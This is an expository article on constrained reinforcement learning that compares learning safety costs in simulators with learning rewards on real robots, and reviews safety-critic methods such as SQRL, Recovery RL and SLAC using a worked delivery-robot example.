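# Separating safety learning from reward learning in constrained reinforcement learning

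## Rewards, costs and simulators in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes the result and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action served its task. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks unsafe events such as falls and collisions. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit.

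An agent can learn about reward and cost in different places. It could learn in a simulator which actions are dangerous, since a crash there does no damage, and learn on the real machine which actions earn reward, since the reward there is the true one. Whether this works depends a good deal on exactly what the engineer separates, and researchers use the same terms for several different kinds of separation.

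### Policies, returns and critics

At every step the agent is in some state: its position, its speed, whatever else matters for what happens next. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

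$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates its effect with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. Many methods therefore also train a critic, a learned function that estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. After each step, the algorithm moves the critic's old estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted estimate for the next state.

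This procedure works for costs as well as rewards. Given costs, it produces a safety critic, which estimates the future cost or the probability of future failure. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) builds on an algorithm that trains a safety critic alongside a reward critic.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of such problems starts from the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function and a limit $d$. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $c_t$ for the cost, the problem is

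$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d .$$

In words: among all the policies whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$, find the one with the highest expected return.

The limit applies to an average across episodes, so some episodes may exceed it if others stay far enough under it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest possible cost, usually zero, so no episode can exceed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write the safety condition. Limiting the expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because this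 total has the same mathematical form as the return. Stricter versions require the agent to respect the limit with probability 1, some of them at every step. Wachi and colleagues note that these usually improve safety but reduce reward.

The word "violation" can mean a single unsafe event, such as a collision, or a policy whose expected cost exceeds $d$. A policy can cause some unsafe events and still have an expected cost of at most $d$.

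### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to its customers. The fast route earns an average reward of 10 per trip, and 5% of trips end in a collision. The slow route earns an average of 6, and 0.5% of trips end in a collision. A collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Each trip is a single decision, so discounting has no effect. The operator will accept collisions on up to 2% of trips, so $d = 0.02$.

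Always taking the fast route breaks the limit. Always taking the slow route respects it, but earns only 6 and leaves three quarters of the permitted risk unused. The robot does better if it randomises. When it takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is

$$0.05\,p + 0.005\,(1-p),$$

which reaches 0.02 at $p = 1/3$. So the best policy takes the fast route one time in three, and it earns $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 = 7.33$ on average.

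There are two oddities here. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that involves no randomness, whereas in this CMDP the randomness is worth 1.33 per trip. And the one-in-three share comes entirely from the collision rates and the limit. The rewards settle which route the robot would prefer, but as long as the fast route pays more, it makes no difference to the share whether it pays 10 or 12. (With more than two options the rewards would matter more, since they would decide between many policies that all meet the limit.)

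### Why cost stays apart from reward

A designer could instead use one signal and subtract a penalty for each accident. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning, came with an example of how this can fail. A self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, so if trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

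The delivery robot shows how poorly a fixed fine can control collisions. With a fine of 80 per collision, the fast route is worth $10 - 0.05 \cdot 80 = 6$ and the slow route $6 - 0.005 \cdot 80 = 5.6$, so the robot always takes the fast route and collides on 5% of trips. With a fine of 100, the values are 5 and 5.5, and the robot always takes the slow route. The robot switches routes at a fine of about 89, with a collision rate of 5% below it and 0.5% above it, so no fine on either side gives the 2% that the operator asked for. If the reward for the fast route rises to 12, a fine of 100 no longer deters the robot, and the collision rate rises tenfold although nothing about the streets has changed.

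Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the objection more generally in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the OpenAI release. A designer cannot work out which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may be unable to learn anything. Ray and colleagues also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A limit on cost expresses this saturation point directly.

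Their other argument, which matters more for learning the two signals separately, is that knowledge about cost should carry over between tasks better than knowledge about reward. A reward for assembling one kind of widget may be useless for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, though Ray and colleagues offer it as a conjecture.

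Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, in which case constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions need specifying, but answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That seems right, but it suggests only that constraints don't make the specification problem worse, not that they solve it.

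### What the agent learns when it "learns safety"

"Learning what is unsafe" sounds like one thing. It can refer to at least four, and so can "learning what is rewarding":

1. The reward function, meaning what each outcome is worth. For the delivery robot, this is how much customers value a parcel that arrives early.
2. The cost function, meaning which events count as unsafe. Somebody has to decide whether brushing against a hedge is a collision.
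3. The dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. How far does the robot slide on wet pavement, and how often does a cyclist come round the corner?
4. The estimates of future return and future cost, which critics supply. The 5% and 0.5% collision rates are estimates of this kind once the robot has to discover them for itself.

An algorithm may learn any of these. Model-based methods, for example, first learn the dynamics and the reward function and then compute a policy from them. The critics depend on everything else on the list and on the policy the agent follows. A safety critic trained in a simulator depends on how the simulator models the wet pavement, so it can be wrong about the real street even if everybody agrees on what a collision is.

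Papers that set out to separate safety from reward separate different items on this list. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) separates an estimate of future failure. It assumes that a label for unsafe states already exists, trains a safety critic in a setting that can tolerate failures, and then uses the critic to restrain the agent on a new task. The first setting has its own task reward, so safety and reward are not strictly separate even there. Yang and colleagues go further and train with the cost signal but without the target task's reward. They transfer a whole policy, which serves as a guide for moving around safely.

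Liu and colleagues survey work on inferring the cost function. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers the rules that experts follow from their behavior, usually with the reward already given. If an expert crossing a grid walks around a region when the straight path would be shorter, the algorithm infers that the region is off limits. Ray and colleagues separate reward and cost only in the specification. The designer supplies them as two signals, and the agent learns from both in the same simulator during the same run.

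Success with one of these separations is rather weak evidence that another will work. If an algorithm infers the right forbidden region from demonstrations, we still don't know whether a safety critic trained in a simulator will work on a real street.

### Simulators and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real system. Given a state and an action, it computes what happens next and what the sensors would register. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe simulation as the cheapest source of experience in robotics, and one where failures are safe. It can also be much faster than collecting data on real robots. In one project they review, thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot. Another project needed 13 real robots and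 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations.

Simulators do not behave exactly like the real systems they model, and this difference is called the sim-to-real gap. The survey *World Models* (2026) divides the gap into a visual part (lighting, textures, camera quality) and a dynamics part (friction, contact, delays in motors and sensors), and still counts it among the main practical obstacles. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists causes ranging from robot limbs that bend to batteries whose voltage drops under load. For a delivery robot, the most worrying cause on the list may be people, because simulated pedestrians, unlike real ones, usually follow preset paths and react in simple ways. Ray and colleagues expected such difficulties to push training from simulators into the real world.

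Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish the gap between the two environments from the performance gap, which is the difference that one particular policy experiences:

$$\left|\, J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \,\right|,$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The same subtraction works for cost. Say the simulated pedestrians are too well behaved, and the simulator puts collisions on the fast route at 3% instead of 5%. The robot would then work out that it can take the fast route 60% of the time and stay at exactly 2%. On real streets this policy collides on $0.6 \cdot 5\% + 0.4 \cdot 0.5\% = 3.2\%$ of trips, well over the limit. Training can make matters worse than an innocent error like this one, because an agent that searches hard for high scores may settle on behaviour that works only thanks to a flaw in the simulator.

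Simulators cannot match reality perfectly, but Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can still transfer if it tolerates the differences. In domain randomization, engineers try to build this tolerance by training the agent across many simulators with different friction, mass, lighting and other properties, hoping that reality falls within the range. This helps less when the physics engine has the wrong structure, since varying the friction of a rigid object will not make it bend.

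### Safe during training or safe afterwards

An agent that learns by trial and error can act unsafely during training. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by when the agent has to be safe. Some aim for safety only once training has converged, which is typical of methods that limit the total cost. Others try to guarantee safety during training as well, typically with a limit on every step.

The delivery robot can fail the stricter test while passing the easier one. Suppose it starts with no knowledge of the routes and tries each one 1,000 times. The expected number of collisions is about 50 on the fast route and 5 on the slow one, or 55 in 2,000 trips. That rate of 2.75% is above the limit, even if the policy the robot finally adopts has a rate of exactly 2%. These collisions can do real damage if the robot learns on a pavement, but not if it learns in a simulator.

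For this reason, Ray and colleagues recommend that researchers report two cost figures: the expected cost of the final policy and the average cost per step over all of training. They admit that a long low-cost stretch can hide high early costs in the second figure. Srinivasan and colleagues explicitly want their limit to hold throughout learning on the new task. *RECREG* (2026) describes a method that uses a shield in both training and deployment. The shield is a filter that replaces the task policy's action when it looks too risky, but a shield that is still learning can let unsafe actions through early on.

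When an agent learns about safety in a simulator and then learns its reward on the real system, "during training" covers both stages. Only collisions on the real system count as harm. The agent still faces real hazards while it learns its reward, so what it learned about safety in simulation has to work there too.

### Four arrangements

Reward and cost can each be learned in a simulator or in the real environment, which gives four combinations. "Learned" here refers to estimates of future return and cost, or to a policy based on them. Learning cost in the simulator and reward in the real environment is meant to keep accidents harmless and rewards accurate. The reverse suits cases where the task is easy to simulate but the hazards are not.

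| Arrangement | Safety learned in | Reward learned in | What the delivery robot takes from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in simulation | Simulator | Simulator | Collision rates and rewards |
| Both in reality | Real system | Real system | Nothing |
| Split arrangement | Simulator | Real system | Collision rates |
| Reverse arrangement | Real system | Simulator | Rewards |

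## The case for learning violations in simulation and rewards in reality

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot find out which actions cause accidents without causing some. Srinivasan and colleagues write that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states." Sergey Levine, a pioneer of deep reinforcement learning, said in a podcast interview (Imbue's *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*, 2023) that a robot practising cleaning dishes by trial and error in someone's home would probably wave its arm around, break the window, break the dishes and then break itself. The split arrangement moves these accidents into a simulator.

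### Why accidents belong in the simulator

The agent only needs a way to learn from failures without serious consequences, and a simulator is one of several. Srinivasan and colleagues also mention robots that move slowly, robots with a human standing by, and records of past car accidents. The advantage of a simulator is that it can produce any number of failures.

That matters because violations are rare in real logs. The delivery robot collides on 0.5% of its trips along the slow route. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, the operator needs about 100 collisions, which means about 20,000 trips. Estimating the average reward takes far fewer. If rewards on the slow route have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, 25 trips give the same relative precision. Worse accidents are rarer still. If the robot seriously injures someone once in 100,000 trips, a log of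 10,000 trips has a 90% chance of containing no such injury. Stevens (2025), in the University of Michigan slides *The Curse of Rarity (and How Simulators Can Help)*, calls this problem a major obstacle to developing autonomous vehicles.

Caution also makes real logs less informative. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that exploratory actions on a real system usually have consequences, so a learning agent cannot explore aggressively. The resulting data vary little and cover only a small part of what the agent could do. For example, if an operator keeps the robot on the slow route, the logs will contain no data about the fast one.

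Engineers still need real data about danger when they use a simulator. Suppose the robot meets a cyclist on 20% of its trips along the fast route and hits the cyclist in a quarter of those encounters, which gives the 5% collision rate. The 20% has to come from real streets, because a simulator has only the encounter rate that its designers give it. Ordinary trip logs are enough to estimate it, since encounters are common and mostly harmless. Measuring how often an encounter ends in a collision would mean hitting real cyclists, so engineers can estimate that rate by simulating a million encounters instead.

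The argument also assumes that what an agent learns about safety carries over to other tasks. A robot's owner may not decide what it should do until after delivery, and in that case the manufacturer cannot train on the reward in advance. Yang and colleagues train their guide without the task's reward, and it can serve many tasks. In their example, an agent knows its own position and the position of a threat. Each task has a different goal, but the agent can learn to avoid the threat in a training environment that contains none of the goals.

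Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) give the most explicit recent defence of the split in *SLAC*, a method for training a two-armed robot on wheels. They use the same safety signal in every environment and for every task. It penalises large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force, none of which depends on the robot's goal. This partly supports the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that knowledge about cost carries over between tasks, though the evidence covers only one robot in two settings.

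### Why the reward belongs on the real system

One task in SLAC is to wipe marker ink off a whiteboard. The reward depends on how ink responds to a moving eraser, and Hu and colleagues list marker traces, sponges and poured water among the things simulators still handle badly. So they left the ink out of the simulation. Their simulated scenes have no task reward and took less than 20 minutes each to build. The robot learned a repertoire of short, varied, safe movements in these scenes, then learned on the real board which movements remove ink.

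After 50 minutes of real practice per task, the robot using SLAC succeeded in 33 of 40 trials across four tasks. Policies that learned the tasks entirely in simulation succeeded in 8 trials, and those that then kept learning on the real robot succeeded in 9. Learning from scratch on the robot produced no successes. SLAC also caused only 5 safety violations during real training, compared with 130 for the policies that learned the tasks in simulation and kept learning on the robot. The other methods that used simulation had an advantage over SLAC, since their simulators included the task reward and the objects it depends on.

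This result is impressive, but it is stronger evidence for SLAC as a whole than for the split by itself. SLAC also changes how the robot acts: it chooses among longer movements instead of making a new decision ten times a second. Learning slowed considerably when Hu and colleagues removed features like this one, but they did not report removing the safety signal in those tests.

Human reactions can be even harder to simulate than ink. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe recommender systems, where the operator often can't tell whether a user saw a recommendation or whether they ignored it because it was bad. Anyone building a simulator would have to guess both.

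Learning rewards in reality still requires someone to turn outcomes into reward numbers. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the effect of a medical treatment may appear anywhere from hours to months later. Hu and colleagues expect that automating the reward signal and resetting the scene after each attempt will take further engineering, whereas a simulator can compute rewards and reset instantly. Real rewards are accurate but can be slow and expensive to obtain, so a rough simulated reward may sometimes be the better choice.

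### Contact, extremes and human behaviour

One objection to learning violations in simulation is that it gives the simulator the job it does worst. Safety depends on the dynamics just as reward does, and simulators often get the dynamics that matter for safety wrong. A collision involves contact, a skid happens at the limit of a tyre's grip, and an accident with a pedestrian depends on what the pedestrian does. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that even domain randomization can underestimate the real cost.

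Hu and colleagues reasonably reply that a robot needs a cruder model to avoid an object than to manipulate it. To wipe the board, the robot has to learn how ink responds to pressure, but it only needs to know roughly where the obstacle next to the board is to avoid it. A coarse simulator can include the reachable surfaces and the dangerous regions even if it gets friction and appearance wrong.

The reply is weaker when the task and the hazard involve the same contact. If the robot has to press hard enough to remove the ink but gently enough not to crack the board, the safety limit depends on the forces that the simulator gets wrong. Crude geometry is not always enough either, since four of the five violations in SLAC came from the task with the obstacle.

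A crude rule such as "stay a metre away from pedestrians" may also work without any model of what pedestrians want. But keeping a distance can't prevent some harms. Ray and colleagues mention systems that give misleading answers about medical emergencies and recommender systems that show users psychologically harmful content. In these cases the harm is a human reaction, and it is as hard to simulate as the reward. The split therefore has no obvious advantage here, and its defenders, who mostly work on robots, have not shown one.

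In 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted that such difficulties would push training into the real world, and recent robotics work partly fits that forecast. Hu and colleagues train on real hardware, as do Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, whose agent learns to drive a real remote-controlled race car. In both cases, however, the robot has already learned about safety in a simulator. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine sounds more committed to real experience, and expects robots to be deployed once they are useful and then to improve from the experience they collect. A simulator could still help them gain the basic competence they need before deployment.

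Engineers can also forget a hazard altogether. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) calls the hazards in Safety Gym, which Achiam helped to create, "crude representations" of those in robotics. Achiam considers the benchmark useful for testing learning procedures but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy. Extra caution does not help much, because if no version of the simulator contains cyclists, the robot will find every simulated corner safe, however wide its margins. Achiam's remedy, which the split between simulation and reality also needs, is to borrow hazard analysis from fields such as nuclear and aerospace engineering, where people try to list what can go wrong before they build anything.

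### New tasks lead to new states

An agent trained in a perfect simulator can still misjudge how dangerous an action is, because the danger depends on what the agent does next. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that reusing a trained policy can do harm, because as the policy changes, the agent meets situations that were absent from its training.

Suppose a robot collides on 5% of its trips along the fast route when it drives carefully and on 30% when it drives recklessly. A safety critic trained on the reckless driving estimates the risk of entering the route at 30%, so the robot avoids it unnecessarily. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that if the data include random behaviour from early in training, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless actions follow it. They therefore train the critic on data from a policy that the critic already restrains.

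The opposite error, underestimating the risk, is more worrying. A critic trained on careful driving estimates the risk at 5%. The owner then gives the robot a new task, delivering hot food, with a reward for speed. The robot now reaches street corners faster than it ever did in training, and the critic's estimates for these states may be too low.

The usual reply is to make the simulated experience as broad as possible. Yang and colleagues give their guide a bonus for reaching new states, and Hu and colleagues reward variety in the robot's movements. This should help, but it can't cover everything in a large environment. Yang and colleagues also prove that a policy that is safe in the training environment stays safe in the target task. The proof assumes that the training environment preserves everything that affects future cost, so it covers a change of reward but not errors in the simulator.

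### Cautious safety estimates and correct reward rankings

The objections show that a simulator's safety estimates will often be wrong. The best argument for learning violations in simulation and rewards in reality is that safety estimates can err harmlessly, by overstating the danger, while errors in reward estimates do harm in either direction.

Let $Q_c(s,a)$ be the true expected future cost of action $a$ in state $s$, given how the agent will behave afterwards, and let $\hat{Q}_c(s,a)$ be the simulator's estimate. An action filter allows the action only if $\hat{Q}_c(s,a) \le d$. If the estimate is never too low, then for every action that the filter allows,

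$$Q_c(s,a) \;\le\; \hat{Q}_c(s,a) \;\le\; d .$$

How far the estimate lies above the truth does not affect safety. As and colleagues prove a similar result for whole policies. If a penalty on simulated cost is large enough to cover the simulator's error, the resulting policy respects the limit in the real environment.

Reward estimates work differently because the agent uses them to choose between options. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the agent may pick an option up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Adding the same amount to every estimate preserves the ranking, but unequal errors can reverse it, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

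The delivery robot illustrates both. Suppose a cautious simulator puts the collision rates at 8% and 1%, when they are really 5% and 0.5%. The robot then takes the fast route one time in seven. It collides on 1.1% of trips, well within the limit of 2%, and earns 6.57 per trip instead of the best possible 7.33. Now suppose that the safety estimates are right, but the simulated customers don't care about speed, so the simulator values the fast route at 5 instead of 10. The slow route, at 6, looks better, and the robot never takes the fast one. Valuing the slow route at 11 would cause the same mistake. An estimate of 7 for the fast route, on the other hand, would do no damage, because the ranking survives. (With three or more routes, the ranking alone would not be enough. The robot would also have to know how much reward each route adds per unit of extra risk.)

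Wendl and colleagues note that an agent may perform poorly while it is learning but has to be safe in every episode. This favours getting a rough safety estimate early and a good reward estimate later, as happens when the agent learns violations in simulation and rewards in reality.

The asymmetry has limits. The margin must be large enough to cover the simulator's error, and the engineer can't determine that size from the simulator alone. If the simulator puts the collision rate on the fast route at 3% when the true rate is 5%, the engineer has to raise the estimate by two thirds to reach the true rate. Too much caution can also make the task impossible. If the estimate is 2.5% for the slow route and higher for the fast one, no policy meets the 2% limit, and the robot can't be deployed. As and colleagues assume that some policy does meet the limit. If none does, they see only two remedies,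 a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

A cautious filter also tends to stay cautious, because if it blocks the fast route, the robot collects no data that could show the route is safer than the simulator suggested. In the example, this loses 0.76 per trip indefinitely, or about 7,600 over 10,000 trips. Wendl and colleagues counter this by rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty about the dynamics, so the range of permitted behaviour grows as the agent collects real data.

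### Predictions for the four arrangements

An engineer chooses separately whether to learn rewards and safety violations in simulation or in reality. For reward, the engineer weighs the return lost to the simulator's errors against the resources needed to collect real rewards. For safety, the engineer weighs the harm from real accidents during learning against the harm from hazards the simulator misses and the reward lost when its errors make the agent too cautious. These comparisons yield a prediction for each arrangement of simulated and real learning.

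| Arrangement | Should win when | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both in simulation | The simulator ranks options correctly and covers the hazards; real accidents are expensive | Learning rewards on the real system adds a lot of return |
| Split arrangement | The simulator ranks options wrongly but covers the hazards; a cautious policy can still do the task | Safety lessons fail on the real system, or caution leaves too little room to learn the reward |
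| Both in reality | The simulator does badly on both signals; accidents are cheap | A simulated safety lesson prevents many accidents at little loss of return |
| Reverse arrangement | The simulator ranks options correctly but misses local hazards; accidents are cheap | Simulated rewards rank the options wrongly on the real system |

The SLAC results fit the prediction for the split, which is expected because Hu and colleagues chose tasks that are hard to simulate. The method of As and colleagues simulates both signals, for cases where a robot has to respect its limit on first contact with the real world and has no real data to learn from. It kept two real robots within their limits and matched or beat ordinary domain randomization on reward.

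The race car is harder to classify. Real training roughly doubled its reward compared with the policy from the simulator, and it stayed within its cost limit throughout. This is only partial evidence against simulating both signals, because Wendl and colleagues had deliberately made the simulator's policy cautious, and some of the gain probably comes from relaxing that caution rather than correcting a wrong reward. Their agent also uses real data to update its dynamics model, and therefore its safety estimate. An agent that learns its reward on the real system also sees real costs and has little reason to discard them, so in practice the split may be mainly a starting point.

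None of the four should win where accidents are unacceptable and nobody can simulate the hazards. Achiam's example is a system that answers medical questions. Even the best constrained algorithm will not make the system's advice reliable unless people first assemble correct medical data and a way to measure errors.

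## Learning to predict failure before learning the task

One way to transfer safety lessons from one setting to another is to first train a failure predictor where accidents do little harm. The predictor then blocks risky actions while the agent learns a new task from its reward.

An early version simply gives survival its own value function. Van Molle, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled Learning of Environment Characteristics for Safe Exploration*, write the value of an action as a sum,

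$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{survival}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{task}}(s,a),$$

and train a separate neural network for each part. Their agent collects coloured items on an 11-by-11 grid, and an episode ends if it hits an obstacle. Crashes, worth −1, train only the survival network, while items, worth +1, train only the task network. When the colour to collect changes, the agent keeps its survival network, learns a new task network, and explores only with moves that the survival network rates as safe. It learned the second task about as fast as an agent that reused one network for everything, and it survived longer, so it collected more per episode.

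Adding the two values has the same weakness as a fixed penalty, though. One crash cancels the reward from one item, and nobody has chosen an acceptable crash rate. Later methods keep the separate survival network but use it to estimate the probability of failure, which the engineer can then limit.

### How SQRL trains and applies its critic

Srinivasan and colleagues introduced SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning", in 2020. It starts from a label $I(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The label is fairly easy to supply, because recognising that a robot has fallen is much easier than listing the movements that make it fall.

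The safety critic has to look further ahead than the label. It estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and it learns this from a Bellman equation, which ties the estimate for one step to the estimate for the next:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \bigl(1 - I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\bigr].$$

If the state is already a failure, the value is 1 and the second term is zero. Otherwise, the value is the average value over the possible next states $s'$ and actions $a'$, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. A fall therefore raises the value of the action just before it, then the one before that, and so on.

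The discount determines how long before a failure the critic can warn of it. Srinivasan and colleagues mostly use a discount of 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1. A fall that is sure to happen in three steps then has a value of 0.34, but one that is sure to happen in seven steps has a value of 0.08, which is below the threshold. The critic's output is therefore only loosely a probability, and it mainly measures imminent danger.

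The filter assigns zero probability to every action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$ and scales up the other probabilities proportionally so that they sum to 1. For example, if the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the filter blocks the first, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

In practice, the algorithm samples several candidate actions, discards the risky ones and picks from the rest. If all of them are risky, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. For the robots in the experiments, this action typically steadies them, and they then receive little reward for the rest of the episode.

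In the second phase, the agent starts from the policy it learned in the first and trains on the new reward. The objective has two extra terms, each with its own multiplier:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, r_{\text{target}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\bigr) + \nu\,\bigl(\epsilon - \hat{Q}_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\bigr) \Bigr].$$

The algorithm adjusts both multipliers as it trains. The first, $\alpha$, keeps the agent exploring by rising when the policy's randomness $\mathcal{H}$ drops below a target $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. The second, $\nu$, rises when the policy proposes actions that the critic rates as riskier than $\epsilon$. The filter already stops the agent from carrying out such actions, but without $\nu$ the policy could keep proposing them. The second phase is therefore a Lagrangian method with an added filter, so safety and reward still share one objective even though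 the agent learned about safety first.

### The pessimism problem

The risk of the next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation depends on which policy chooses it. Reckless actions from early in training would make the critic too pessimistic, so Srinivasan and colleagues train it on data from a policy that the critic already filters. Because the critic and the filtered policy depend on each other, the algorithm alternates between them. It runs the latest filtered policy for a few episodes, updates the critic on them, and filters again. During this phase it favors actions just below the threshold, which provide the most information about where the boundary lies.

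The alternation can get stuck at the beginning. An untrained critic predicts that most actions will fail, so the filter rejects nearly all of them, including the ones that would earn reward. To avoid this, Srinivasan and colleagues depart from their own definition and draw $a'$ from the unfiltered policy when they compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This allows training to start but probably leaves some of the pessimism in place, because the estimate still counts failures that the filter would have prevented.

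### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure within $\epsilon$. The proof needs four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

1. After the first phase, the critic is exactly right about every state and action it has experienced.
2. An action either cannot lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above $\epsilon$.
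3. The data from the first phase cover all the states and actions that the agent meets in the second.
4. Every safe state offers some action that can lead to another safe state.

The third assumption fails when the new task leads to unfamiliar states. A robot that learned to walk safely at one speed will reach new postures at a higher speed, and the critic then has to extrapolate. The first assumption doesn't help, because it covers only what the critic was trained on.

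The second assumption also excludes many real hazards, which consist of small, repeated risks. Suppose that every step carries a 1% risk of falling. With a discount of 0.7, the correct value of $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.023, well below the threshold of 0.1, so the robot carries on even with a perfect critic. Over 100 steps, it falls with a probability of 63%. The assumption excludes this case because 1% is neither zero nor above 10%.

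"Exactly right" also means right about the dynamics of the first phase. If that phase ran in a simulator, the proof does not cover a real robot that slides further than the simulated one.

### The bridge, the quadruped and the cube

In the first of three experimental tasks, an agent with unsteady movements can reach its goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a long detour. Every method that Srinivasan and colleagues tried eventually learned the task well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, failing in about 1% of episodes. The threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 it took the detour, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

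The second task raises a four-legged robot's walking speed from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. With SQRL, the robot fell around 5% of the time while it learned. An agent with the same pre-training but no safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a five-fingered hand that has practised quarter turns of a cube has to rotate it 50% further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained agent scored higher. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower score to excessive caution, which a pessimistic critic would produce.

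The results show that a failure predictor can still work after a change of task and, in one variant, a 25% increase in foot friction. Because the target tasks were also simulated, the results don't test whether the predictor transfers from simulation to the real world.

### A fallback policy for blocked actions

When every candidate action looks dangerous, SQRL can only choose the least risky one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) adds a second policy as a fallback. This policy learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate, and it takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. The task policy learns from reward alone, so its objective no longer needs the $\nu$ term.

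The critic and the fallback policy both train on recorded violations before the task begins. In one simulated task, a gripper has to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. The recordings for this task contain 20,000 steps, 363 of which show a violation. Performance collapsed without this pre-training, but dropped much less when Thananjeyan and colleagues stopped updating the two components during the task. Even 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

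Whenever the fallback policy steps in, the algorithm records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy therefore learns that proposing risky actions leads to interventions that yield little reward. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated settings and 3 times better on a surgical robot. SQRL, one of the other methods, used the same pre-trained critic, so the simulated comparison is a fair test of how to use a critic. But the ratio exaggerates differences between fairly safe methods. With 100 successes, going from four violations to two nearly doubles it. The robot experiment included only two other methods and ran each method only three times.

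In the block task, the fallback policy was already in control for at least 95% of the violations, so in those cases the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late, and the fallback policy could not avoid it. On the surgical robot, which worked from camera images, the fallback policy was not in control for any of the violations, because the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

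The surgical robot's critic also learned about safety from the robot itself rather than in a simulator. It trained on 6,000 steps, including 649 violations that the researchers produced by steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle. This was acceptable because the obstacles were plastic, but researchers could not collect data on pedestrians this way.

### Judging an action by the best possible rescue

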